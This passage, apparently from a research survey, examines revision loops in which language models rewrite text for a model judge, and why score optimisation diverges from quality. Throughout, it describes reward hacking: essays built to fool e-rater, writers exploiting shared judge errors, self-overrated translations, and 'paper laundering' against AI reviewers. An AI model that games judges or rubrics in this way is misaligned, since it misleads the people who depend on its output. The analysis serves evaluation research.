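Autoreason won three of the five tasks, and critique-and-revise won the other two. Autoreason made about six model calls per pass and 60 to 150 per task, compared with roughly 15 for most of the other loops.

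All the judges were language models, and the final panel used the same model, Sonnet 4, as the judges inside the loop. Autoreason had therefore repeatedly selected text that Sonnet 4 ranked highly before Sonnet 4 graded the results. It might have won this comparison without producing text that human readers would find any better. The project's public files include materials for a blind human evaluation, in which raters would see the results of Autoreason, critique-and-revise and a single unrevised draft under random codes. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT report no human ratings there, and they acknowledge in their paper that they haven't yet carried out such an evaluation.

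Two further comparisons on the go-to-market strategy make Autoreason's lead look less secure. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, Autoreason beat three of the other loops 7–0 but lost 6–1 to the conservative one. They also ran critique-and-revise for 90 passes to match the number of calls Autoreason had used. The 90-pass text scored lowest, with 11 points out of 21, but the 15-pass text scored 16, just ahead of Autoreason's 15. In the main comparison on this task, Autoreason had scored a perfect 35 and critique-and-revise only 13. The Autoreason texts had different lengths and probably came from different runs, so results based on one run per task may depend heavily on chance.

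The evidence for stopping after two wins comes from the same task. The loop reached that point at pass 15, but the researchers let it continue. Seven judges then compared the texts from passes 15 and 25, and six preferred the earlier one. The judges inside the loop had accepted each replacement in between as an improvement, yet together the changes seem to have made the text worse. This comparison covers only one pair of texts, and the seven judges were copies of one model, so their votes don't count as seven independent opinions.

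### Weaker and stronger writers

Autoreason's results depended heavily on which model did the writing. With Haiku 3.5, a small and cheap model, all seven judges ranked Autoreason first on each of three tasks, while all four simpler loops scored below Haiku's unrevised drafts on average. The judges were Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the writer, which could explain the success. But in a separate test, Autoreason still beat the unrevised drafts when Haiku also did the judging inside the loop, by 20.7 points to 18.3 out of 28.

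Llama 3.1 8B, an even weaker model, did slightly better without Autoreason. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT suggest that the alternatives the model wrote were too similar to give the judges much choice.

Sonnet 4.6, a stronger writer than Sonnet 4, caused the opposite problem. On the notification-system task, the judges kept preferring the latest synthesis, and the loop ran for 50 passes without stopping. Its final text ranked last, with 7 points out of 35. When the researchers required a new version to win by at least two points, the loop stopped after 15 passes, but the text still ranked near the bottom.

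Limiting the task worked better. With a 500-word limit and a fixed set of facts, Autoreason came first on a startup pitch, with 30 points to the runner-up's 27. It also won on a short policy memo but lost on an incident report, where there was little to decide beyond filling in the facts. Even with such limits, the loop didn't always stop on its own. It reached the 25-pass cap in all five repeated runs of a limited policy task.

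SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT conclude that Autoreason helps middling models most, because these models can write good alternatives but can't reliably choose between them. That is plausible, but the comparison mixes different tasks and covers only three to five per model. They also tested Autoreason on programming problems, where hidden test cases determine whether an answer is correct. The version they used there has no judges or vote, so the results don't show whether the panel works.

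### How many passes it takes

Autoreason's own figures for the number of passes before stopping conflict:

| Runs | Passes before stopping |
|---|---|
| Five main tasks, one run each | 10 to 28 |
| The same tasks, three further runs each | 2 to 15, average 7.3 |
| Analysis of 17 runs | Average 3.9 |

Differences in the judges may explain part of this. Asking them to reason about each text before ranking cut the number of passes on the go-to-market task from 14 or 15 to 5, and later experiments used judges that reasoned first.

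The average of 3.9 looks like an error. The 17 runs are supposed to include the five main tasks, which took 15, 12, 10, 15 and 28 passes. These add up to 80, so the average would be at least 4.7 even if the other 12 runs had taken no passes. The analysis also counts all 17 runs as having stopped, although they are supposed to include five repeats of the go-to-market task, one of which was still going when it reached its 30-pass limit.

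### Revising before answering

Developers can train a model to criticise and revise its work while it reasons, before it gives an answer, instead of running a loop around a finished draft. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much ordinary reasoning helps. It raised the score of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, from 24.6 to 73.9 on a mathematics competition, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. When models reasoned about writing, they mostly planned and rarely checked or revised a draft, though they often checked and revised their work in mathematics.

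To teach this habit, the researchers ran a loop with a separate writer and judge. The writer produced an answer, and the judge scored it and wrote comments. The writer then rephrased the comments as its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the answer. The researchers kept a round only if it raised the score. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 3,000 of the resulting examples, so that it learned to criticize and revise its own answers.

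Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for the answer and another for the reasoning. For the answer reward, Rₐ, a judge compares the answer with a good reference text. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. For the process reward, Rₚ, a model picks out each passage in which the writer criticises its draft. A passage earns +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a fix that suits the rubric, and the final answer carries out that fix. Otherwise it earns −1. Rₚ is the average over these passages, and the total is

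R = 0.25Rₐ + 0.75Rₚ if Rₐ > 0, and R = 0 if Rₐ = 0

The condition prevents the writer from earning rewards for impressive self-criticism that leads to a poor answer. Suppose one answer beats the reference, and three of its four criticisms are sound. Rₚ is then (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the total is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Another answer loses to the reference, although all four of its criticisms are sound. Without the condition, it would earn 0.75, more than the better answer, instead of nothing.

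Under the formula, an answer that beats the reference but whose criticisms are all unsound earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, less than a losing answer gets. This discourages pointless self-criticism but can penalize good writing. Liu and colleagues don't appear to have tested a milder penalty.

Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the examples raised its WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. A version trained only on the final answers reached 76.7, so the written-out criticism seems to have helped. Reinforcement learning with the answer reward alone raised the score to 82.2, and adding the process reward raised it to 83.8 while making the reasoning 20% shorter. A language model produced all these scores. Three human experts agreed with about 90% of the verdicts from the judges used to build the training data. However, the experts reviewed each judge's score and reasons without first scoring the texts themselves,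 which probably made them more likely to agree.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. It makes the amount of computation predictable and limits how far a text can drift, but it gives a draft that needs one correction as many rounds as a draft that needs ten.

A second approach is to stop when further rounds no longer bring enough improvement. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, weigh the expected gain against the cost. If the loop looks only one round ahead, it should continue when

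β × expected rise in score > cost of a round

where β is the value of raising the score from 0 to 1. Suppose that is worth 50 cents and a round costs 1 cent. A round that should raise the score by 0.03 is worth 1.5 cents, so it pays to continue. One that should raise it by 0.01 is worth only half a cent, so it's time to stop. The full method also considers what later rounds might add.

Hammar and colleagues tested this on code, where a program measured correctness, speed and memory use. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and their stopping rule gave better value than earlier ones. The loop always kept the best version so far, so an unsuccessful round cost money but didn't make the code worse.

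With prose, the best score so far can rise by luck. Suppose a judge scores equally good drafts 6, 7 or 8 at random, with equal probability. After three drafts, there is a 70% chance that at least one has scored 8, which can look like progress. A rule that ends the loop when scores stop rising may therefore keep a lucky draft or allow extra rounds that improve nothing.

Wu and colleagues propose stopping the loop once two consecutive rounds have each changed less than 2% of the text and altered its length by less than 3%. GPT-5.5 reached this point after two or three rounds on average. The rule needs no judge, so a judge's preferences can't prolong the loop, but small edits may only mean that the writing model can't find further improvements. When Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts, it preferred the tenth revision every time and scored its style at 5.0, against 4.1 for the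 first revision. GPT-5.5 had made most of its changes in the first round or two of these runs, so the small edits that followed seem unlikely to justify a gain of almost a full point.

Autoreason stops when the judges choose the unchanged version over its revisions. This tests directly whether a revision is worth having, without requiring scores that are comparable between rounds. But the rule only works if the judges sometimes choose the old text. With Sonnet 4.6 they rarely did, so the loop still needs a maximum number of passes.

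None of these studies compared the stopping rules on the same prose with human readers. Developers often combine the rules. When creating their training examples, Liu and colleagues stopped rewriting an answer once it reached a target score or had gone through three rounds.

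## Why optimising a score pulls it away from quality

A good stopping rule can't fix a revision loop whose scores no longer track quality. Designers of essay-scoring programs faced this problem decades before language models could judge prose. The problem is easy to see in those older programs because it's possible to list everything that goes into their scores.

Ellis Page developed the first automated essay grader in the 1960s. Perelman explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that Page separated the qualities a teacher cares about, such as apt word choice, from features a computer can count, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. He called a countable feature a "prox". Students with better diction tend to use rarer words, so the count helps predict a teacher's grade, even though a rare word can be wrong for its context.

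### E-rater and the essays written to fool it

E-rater is a later program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. It was still part of GRE scoring when Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) used it in *AI-generated Essays* to grade essays by language models. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) report in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* that it measured 11 features, including grammar and spelling errors, the number and length of paragraphs, and the rarity and length of the words. An essay's score is a weighted sum of these features. ETS set the weights by regression, so that the sum best predicted human grades on a large set of essays.

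The essay-scoring program e-rater worked well on ordinary essays. On the GRE task in which students argue for a position, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. That version of e-rater used no features specific to the essay's topic.

E-rater worked much less well when people wrote for it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told 27 people how the program worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked them for essays that would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers graded the 63 essays from 1 to 6. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Six of those were only half a point too high, which could be ordinary disagreement, but eight were too high by two points or more. The most successful tricks were repeating the same paragraphs and repeating one paragraph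 with light rewording. Only 10 of the 24 attempts to score too low succeeded.

The same researchers had earlier tested e-rater on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, and its score was within a point of a human reader's 93% of the time. On the trick essays this fell to about 65%, while the human readers' agreement with each other fell only from 99% to 92%.

In 2014 Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of elaborate nonsense. One sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman's paper *BABEL Generator* reports the scores that e-rater gave 38 of these essays on a GRE practice website. Sixteen got the top score of 6, eighteen got 5 and four got 4. The four that got 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, while every essay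 with a 6 had at least 896.

ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor repeated the test on a larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They attribute the high scores to e-rater adding up an essay's features without checking whether the combination is normal. BABEL essays have few spelling mistakes, plenty of transition words and a sophisticated vocabulary, so the sum is high.

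Cahill and colleagues then trained a detector on e-rater's own features. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real exam essays. E-rater was therefore already measuring what made the nonsense essays abnormal, but its scoring formula did not use that information.

Perelman objects that students can't take the generator into an exam, but they can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. The evidence on these milder tricks is mixed. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of scores unchanged, but 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. E-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long passages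 that are fluent and well organised but slightly off topic.

### Selecting luck along with quality

Choosing the highest-scoring draft favours drafts that the judge happened to overrate, so the score can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit the judge's errors.

Suppose the quality of a writer's drafts is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is a draft's quality plus an independent error, which is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

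The highest of 100 values from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The highest of 100 scores is therefore about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When quality and error both average 0, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two variances are equal here, so half the score is quality and half is luck, and the chosen draft has an average quality of 1.8.

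A reported improvement of 3.5 would be twice the actual gain, but the gain is real, and choosing from more drafts would increase it. If the error's variance were three times as large, only a quarter of the improvement in score would be an improvement in quality, but choosing the highest-scoring draft would still be the right decision. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

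### Finding the rare draft that fools the judge

Now suppose that one draft in 1,000 contains a trick, like the repeated paragraphs that fooled e-rater. The trick adds 5 to the draft's score and takes 2 from its quality. These are the average results of choosing the highest-scoring draft:

| Number of drafts | Score | Quality | Quality if the trick didn't exist | Chance that the chosen draft has the trick |
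|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 45% |

With 10 drafts, the trick hardly ever turns up. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft has it, and that draft usually gets the highest score. The top score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows, so nothing in the judge's output shows that the highest-scoring draft of 1,000 is worse on average than the highest-scoring draft of 10.

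A user would typically see a draft whose quality is well above or well below the average of 0.6. The chosen draft's quality averages 2.3 without the trick and −1.5 with it. The second figure is worse than the quality of most of the drafts the judge rejected. The overall average is 0.55 × 2.3 + 0.45 × (−1.5), or about 0.6.

Best-of-n selection can exploit a trick for raising the score only if one of the drafts happens to contain it. In a revision loop, the writer often sees the judge's rubric and comments, so its position is more like that of Powers and colleagues' 27 writers. Reinforcement learning can make a trick more common once it has received a high reward, even if it first appeared in only one draft in 1,000.

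### Why an accurate judge can still be exploitable

The judge in this example picks the better of two random drafts 75% of the time, close to the accuracy of the best reward models on Reddit stories. If the trick didn't exist, its accuracy would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A test of the judge weights each kind of text by how often it occurs, so mistakes on rare texts barely affect the result. Only about two pairs in 1,000 would include a draft with the trick. The judge would choose the worse draft in 92% of those pairs, but two mistakes make no visible difference among the 250 or so it makes anyway. A search for high scores instead picks out the rare texts that the judge overrates most.

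A larger test of the same kind would measure the 75% more precisely, but it wouldn't make the trick easier to notice. A test that used only human stories might not contain the trick at all. E-rater's correlation of 0.79 was a sound result for student essays, but it didn't reveal e-rater's vulnerability to BABEL.

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can still produce worse writers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered directly, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, as measured by a larger model. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so the result doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference.

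### How quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the whole course of over-optimisation, for which they needed a single scale for different amounts of optimisation. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a writer's output has moved from what it was originally:

KL = Σ P(text) × log(P(text) / P₀(text))

P₀ is the probability that the original writer would produce a text, and P is the probability after optimisation. The sum is over all possible texts, and the logarithm is natural.

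Suppose a writer opens 10% of its stories with the weather before training and 50% after. Counting only this choice, KL is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or 0.51. If training had changed nothing, KL would be 0.

For best-of-n, KL follows directly from the number of drafts:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 for 10 drafts, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Even a very large increase in the number of drafts therefore moves the output only moderately.

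Gao and colleagues optimised writers against proxies of different sizes and scored the results with their "gold" model. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α largely determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 147 drafts, with a gain of 1.0. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 drafts and 0.66 with 60,000. The peak is quite flat, so choosing from several times too many drafts mainly wastes computation and lowers quality only slightly.

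The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality fell less when text was optimised against them. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger writer started out better and gained less from optimisation, but it over-optimised no more than the smaller one. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of writer, so this last result is tentative.

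Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n at a much higher KL. Some of the changes it makes to a writer raise KL without affecting either score, so KL isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Penalising KL during training worked much like stopping earlier and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL.

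The reference standard in these experiments was itself a model, with 6 billion parameters against the proxies' 3 million to 3 billion. The curves don't account for its mistakes, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as the main limitation of their study. The writers were also versions of GPT-3 answering general instructions, so someone revising essays today can't use the measured values of α and β to work out how many drafts are safe. Human ratings of revised essays and of trained writers give more direct evidence.

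### Which errors make quality fall

If scoring errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so such errors alone can't explain why quality eventually falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to texts unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

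Scoring errors unrelated to quality can still do harm if very large ones are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores go mostly to texts with enormous scoring errors, and among these texts a higher score can go with lower quality. It finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed.

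*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that extreme errors probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models it examined didn't produce extreme scores often enough. It suggests that the errors depend on quality, so whatever makes the proxy overrate a text also tends to make the text worse. The trick in the best-of-n example has both effects.

The same paper gives an example in which optimisation fails even though the judge's errors average out to zero at every level of quality. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about texts with quality above 1 or below -1, but its errors on the middling texts in between have a standard deviation of 2. To score 8, a text needs either a quality of 8, which practically never occurs, or middling quality and a large error in its favour. A hard enough search therefore always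 selects a middling text. The paper gives this text's quality as approaching 0, but the limit should be 1, because texts at the top of the middling range need the smallest error to reach a high score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption that error is unrelated to quality. They conclude that dropping it doesn't change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both error and quality are rare. The example with the middling texts suggests that their conclusion can't hold for every kind of dependence.

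Even where a result about unlimited search holds, it may not help in practice. In the best-of-n example, average quality falls to about −0.75 with 10,000 drafts, when nearly every winner has the trick. With more drafts, the search starts to find better ones among those with the trick, and the average is back up to 0.3 with a million. A realistic number of drafts could therefore be too small to get past the dip.

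### When the writer and the judge share a model

In many revision loops, one model both writes and judges, so the writer's habits are more likely to match the judge's mistakes. If a model treats a stale metaphor as a sign of good style, it will tend to use the metaphor when it writes and reward it when it judges. If it has learned a false claim, it may put the claim in an essay and then approve it. A judge built on another model might share these faults, since developers train their models on much of the same text, but it has a better chance of detecting them.

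The best-of-n example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the writer uses the trick in one draft in 100 instead of one in 1,000, while the judge still gives any particular text the same score. The average quality of the highest-scoring of 100 drafts then falls from 1.5 to just below 0, because the writer more often produces texts that the judge overrates.

A fault shared equally by every draft doesn't affect which one wins. If all 100 drafts contain the same false claim and the judge misses it, every score is too high by the same amount. Selection can't remove the claim, and the judge's comments won't mention it. Running the judge in a separate context doesn't help, because the judge still uses the same underlying model as the writer and makes the same error.

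Shared errors can also hide over-optimisation. If the reference standard shares an error with the judge, revisions that exploit it raise both scores, and the text appears to improve. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, which could make a test against a gold model misleading. If their gold model shared some of the proxies' errors, their curves would understate over-optimisation.

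The same doubt applies to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, in which the writers, judges and reference model all belong to the Qwen3 family. A limited check with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

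## What human raters found when text was revised against a judge

Human readers can catch errors that a writer, a judge and a reference model all share, but few studies of revision loops ask people to read the revised text. The most detailed study that does is still the 2024 experiment that produced the happiness essay, although both of its models are long out of date.

### The essay-editing experiment

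Pan and colleagues started with 23 college application essays collected in 2019, before applicants could easily have had help from a language model. Either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 rewrote each essay five times, and the same model scored every version overall and on each heading of the rubric.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The writer saw either one or three, and so did the judge, which makes four combinations. Each combination used 23 essays, producing 92 series of six versions per model.

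Pan and colleagues call the judge inside the loop the online judge. Its input included earlier rounds as well as the current version. They also had the same model act as an offline judge, which scored each version by itself and had no influence on the next rewrite. Three human graders scored each version, also without seeing any other version from the same series. All the graders were native English speakers, and the researchers first tested them on essays of known quality, such as one by a professional essayist or a middle-school pupil.

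With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the graders gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then climbed well above the graders' and levelled off, while the graders' scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the graders' throughout.

The graders' scores kept rising only for conventions, the rubric's heading for grammar and punctuation. Scores for depth, details and style stopped rising after one rewrite or even fell in the last few rewrites.

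Small changes could raise the online judge's scores, as they did for the choral speaking essay, which GPT-3.5 revised. After the first rewrite, the judge gave the essay 7 for depth and recommended more reflection on what the experience meant. The second rewrite changed some words in the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end, about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The five paragraphs in between stayed the same. The score for depth rose to 9, and the scores for style, details and originality each rose by a point.

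The gap between judge and graders was smaller with GPT-4. The graders' scores lagged behind the online judge's in the middle rounds but rose again later. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though a comparison of two models can't establish that.

With GPT-3.5, the online judge's scores clearly diverged from the graders' when the writer and the judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role got three rounds and the other got one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the mixed settings include more of it than the setting where both roles got one round.

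### Why the scores separated

Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that the writer and the judge share because they are the same model.

The offline judge is hard to fit into this explanation because it agreed with the graders, even though it was the same model, used the same rubric and read the same essays. If the mistakes came from the model alone, the offline judge should have made them too. The two judges differed in what they had seen before, and that difference probably caused most of the inflation. A judge that has just recommended more reflection may score a version with two new sentences of reflection higher because the revision followed its advice.

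That account doesn't easily explain why the gap shrank in the mixed settings, where the judge also saw earlier rounds. But each setting had only 23 essays, so one gap can be statistically significant and another not, even when they are nearly the same size.

Scores can also inflate when the judge sees almost none of the revision history. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then criticised and revised their own translations for ten rounds. At each step, the model saw only the latest translation or feedback. It deducted one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so scores ranged from 0 for a perfect translation to −25 for the worst.

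One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but left "four rats" in place. GPT-4 scored the three versions −11, −10 and 0, while the human rater scored them −11, −12 and −11.

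The rater, a graduate student, scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first round and after the tenth for each of three models. The scores showed no measurable improvement. Over the ten rounds, GPT-4's average overestimate of its own work grew from 8.1 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. One rater is weak evidence, but an automatic comparison with professional translations showed the same pattern.

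Part of this growth comes from how the loop worked. It accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so scores could never fall, and any chance overestimate stayed. When Xu and colleagues used best-of-n instead, the overestimate also grew with the number of candidates, from 8.8 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32 for the smallest Llama 2 model. Choosing by a noisy score produces this growth even if the judge isn't biased toward its own text.

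Another of their experiments gives better evidence that models favor their own style. They had each model paraphrase another system's translations in its own style. The paraphrases scored worse on the automatic measure, but the models treated them as improvements.

The revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to a second automatic measure. The essay graders likewise found that later rounds improved the surface of the text and little else. The model made real corrections when Xu and colleagues replaced its own criticism with feedback from a program that could see the correct translation. The program reported where each error was and how serious it was, but didn't supply the right words. With this feedback, GPT-4 removed the mention of rats in its first revision, and the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. A judge of personal essays can't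 be given the same help, because a personal essay has no correct version.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist good corrections to their own drafts. The drafts were instruction-following exercises, so a program could verify that each fix was right. Models from four families were offered these fixes, sometimes to a draft the model had written earlier in the same conversation and sometimes to another model's draft. The study found no detectable difference in how the models treated fixes to their own drafts and fixes to others'. With the essays, the problem was nearly the opposite of resistance, because the judge was too easily satisfied with the changes.

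### Patent drafts and one attorney

Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, ran a revision loop on professional documents with much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol turned scientific reports into draft patent applications, and a separate judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities. In one version of the loop, the writer received the judge's report before each revision. In the other, the writer was only told to revise and improve the draft. The judge's average scores for nine inventions were:

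| Writer's reasoning setting | First draft | Round 4, generic revision | Round 4, with the judge's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

In the first row, most of the gain came from generic revision, which added 0.90 points; the judge's report added another 0.38. In the second row, generic revision produced about half the gain. Scores levelled off under generic revision but were still rising in round 4 when the writer had the report. The continued rise could reflect good advice, but it could also reflect the writer learning what this particular judge scores highly.

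To see whether the judge's scores meant anything to a professional, Koike-Akino and colleagues had a patent attorney score 22 drafts on the same five qualities:

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how fully the draft describes the invention) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.57 |
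| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to the patent office's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation was 0.72, but the judge's agreement with the attorney varied widely by criterion. They ranked the drafts similarly on figures and disclosure but hardly agreed on resilience. A revision loop that raised the overall score by improving the figures would probably please the attorney, but one that raised it through resilience might not.

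The judge's and the attorney's scores for claims had a correlation of only 0.10, which could be a concern because claims define what a patent protects. However, the scores differed by only 0.32 points on average. The correlation may be low because the drafts' claims were so similar in quality that there was little to rank.

For the other four qualities, the average absolute difference between the two scores equals the average of the judge's score minus the attorney's, to two decimal places. The judge must therefore have scored practically every draft at least as high as the attorney did, so a draft it scored as ready to file could still have needed a lot of work.

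Koike-Akino and colleagues report no attorney scores from before and after revision. They caution that a higher score from the automated judge doesn't establish that an expert would consider the text improved. They also had only one attorney, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed.

### Scientific papers and rescored originals

Some conferences are trying out reviews by language models, which gives scientists a reason to revise their papers for an automated judge. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use the term "paper laundering" for fully automated revision that changes only a paper's text, with no new experiments, to suit the AI reviewer's preferences. They accept that AI can make papers more readable, but argue that laundering makes papers more alike without adding substance.

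In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested how well this works on 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences, about a third of which had been rejected. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviewed and edited each paper for ten rounds. It scored each paper overall from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The researchers tried three editing prompts. One allowed only superficial changes, one neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes, and one allowed anything that might get the paper accepted, including false results.

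With the first prompt, 36% of papers ended with a higher score. This sounds like a substantial success rate until one compares it with what happened when the model simply scored the unedited papers again:

| Editing prompt | Higher score | Same score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited papers rescored) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Neutral | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Superficial changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
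| Anything allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Superficial editing raised the share of papers with higher scores by about nine percentage points and lowered the share with lower scores by about six. The effect was larger for rejected papers, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower. The neutral prompt, which Hatzel and colleagues adapted from Baumann and colleagues, had too small an effect to meet their threshold for statistical significance.

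The prompt that permitted cheating brought no extra benefit overall. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the editor's safety training mostly kept it from inventing evidence, or that its changes left the papers inconsistent. However, the percentages for this prompt fit a total of 660 papers rather than 984, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

No human reviewed the edited papers, as Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the edits clarified or reorganised the text, which could help human readers too, but this was not tested. Testing it would take many reviewers, because two human reviews of the same paper in this collection had a correlation of only 0.26.

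### Complaints that disappeared without a fix

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what revision changed by simulating a conference. They used 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and 100 papers that language models wrote on the same topics. The reviewers in the current version are GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Papers that scored below 6 out of 10 went back for revision based on the reviews, for up to six rounds in total.

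The first revision raised average scores by 0.26 to 0.43 points, depending on the reviewer and on who had written the paper. Some of this increase may not be due to the revision. The human papers were chosen for revision because all three reviewers had scored them below 6, and papers chosen for low scores tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changes them. Li and colleagues do not report rescoring unedited papers, as Hatzel and colleagues did to account for chance.

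Polishing the prose had an effect of about the same size. In a separate test, a model reworded human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the model polished 40% of the text.

Li and colleagues then checked 22 revised papers by hand. They used GPT-5 to find criticisms that appeared in the reviews of each original paper but not in those of its revision. They set aside 56 that no rewriting could have answered, such as requests for new experiments. Two annotators compared the relevant passages for the other 174 and judged that the revisions had addressed 81, or 47%.

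Li and colleagues see this as consistent with the higher scores. It also means that the reviewers stopped mentioning 93 problems that the revision hadn't fixed. They may have been satisfied by a change that didn't solve the problem, or they may have picked different faults the second time. A writer who watched only the reviews would have believed that all 174 problems were fixed. The annotators judged individual criticisms, not whole papers, so their judgments don't show whether the revised papers were better overall.

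Some human-written papers still had low scores after the sixth round. Most were about the limits or risks of AI, including analyses of model failures, bias audits, and studies of ways to get around safety training. GPT-5.5 gave this group an average score of 5.00 before revision and 4.75 at the end. Human reviewers had rated several of them more favorably, and ICLR had accepted some.

Any list of papers whose scores stayed low will include some that deserved low scores. To account for this, Li and colleagues paired each paper of this kind with a paper that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. All three models scored the methods papers higher, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. An author who kept revising until such a model gave a high score might have to tone down the findings that made the paper worth writing.

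The reviewers also differed from people in favoring papers by language models, which they scored higher on average than human papers. Li and colleagues took the 15 matched pairs in which this preference was strongest and showed them to annotators without saying who had written each paper. The annotators chose the human paper 57% of the time and the model's paper 33% of the time, and the rest were ties. These were the most extreme pairs, so the reviewers' typical errors were probably smaller.

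### Papers that human readers preferred after revision

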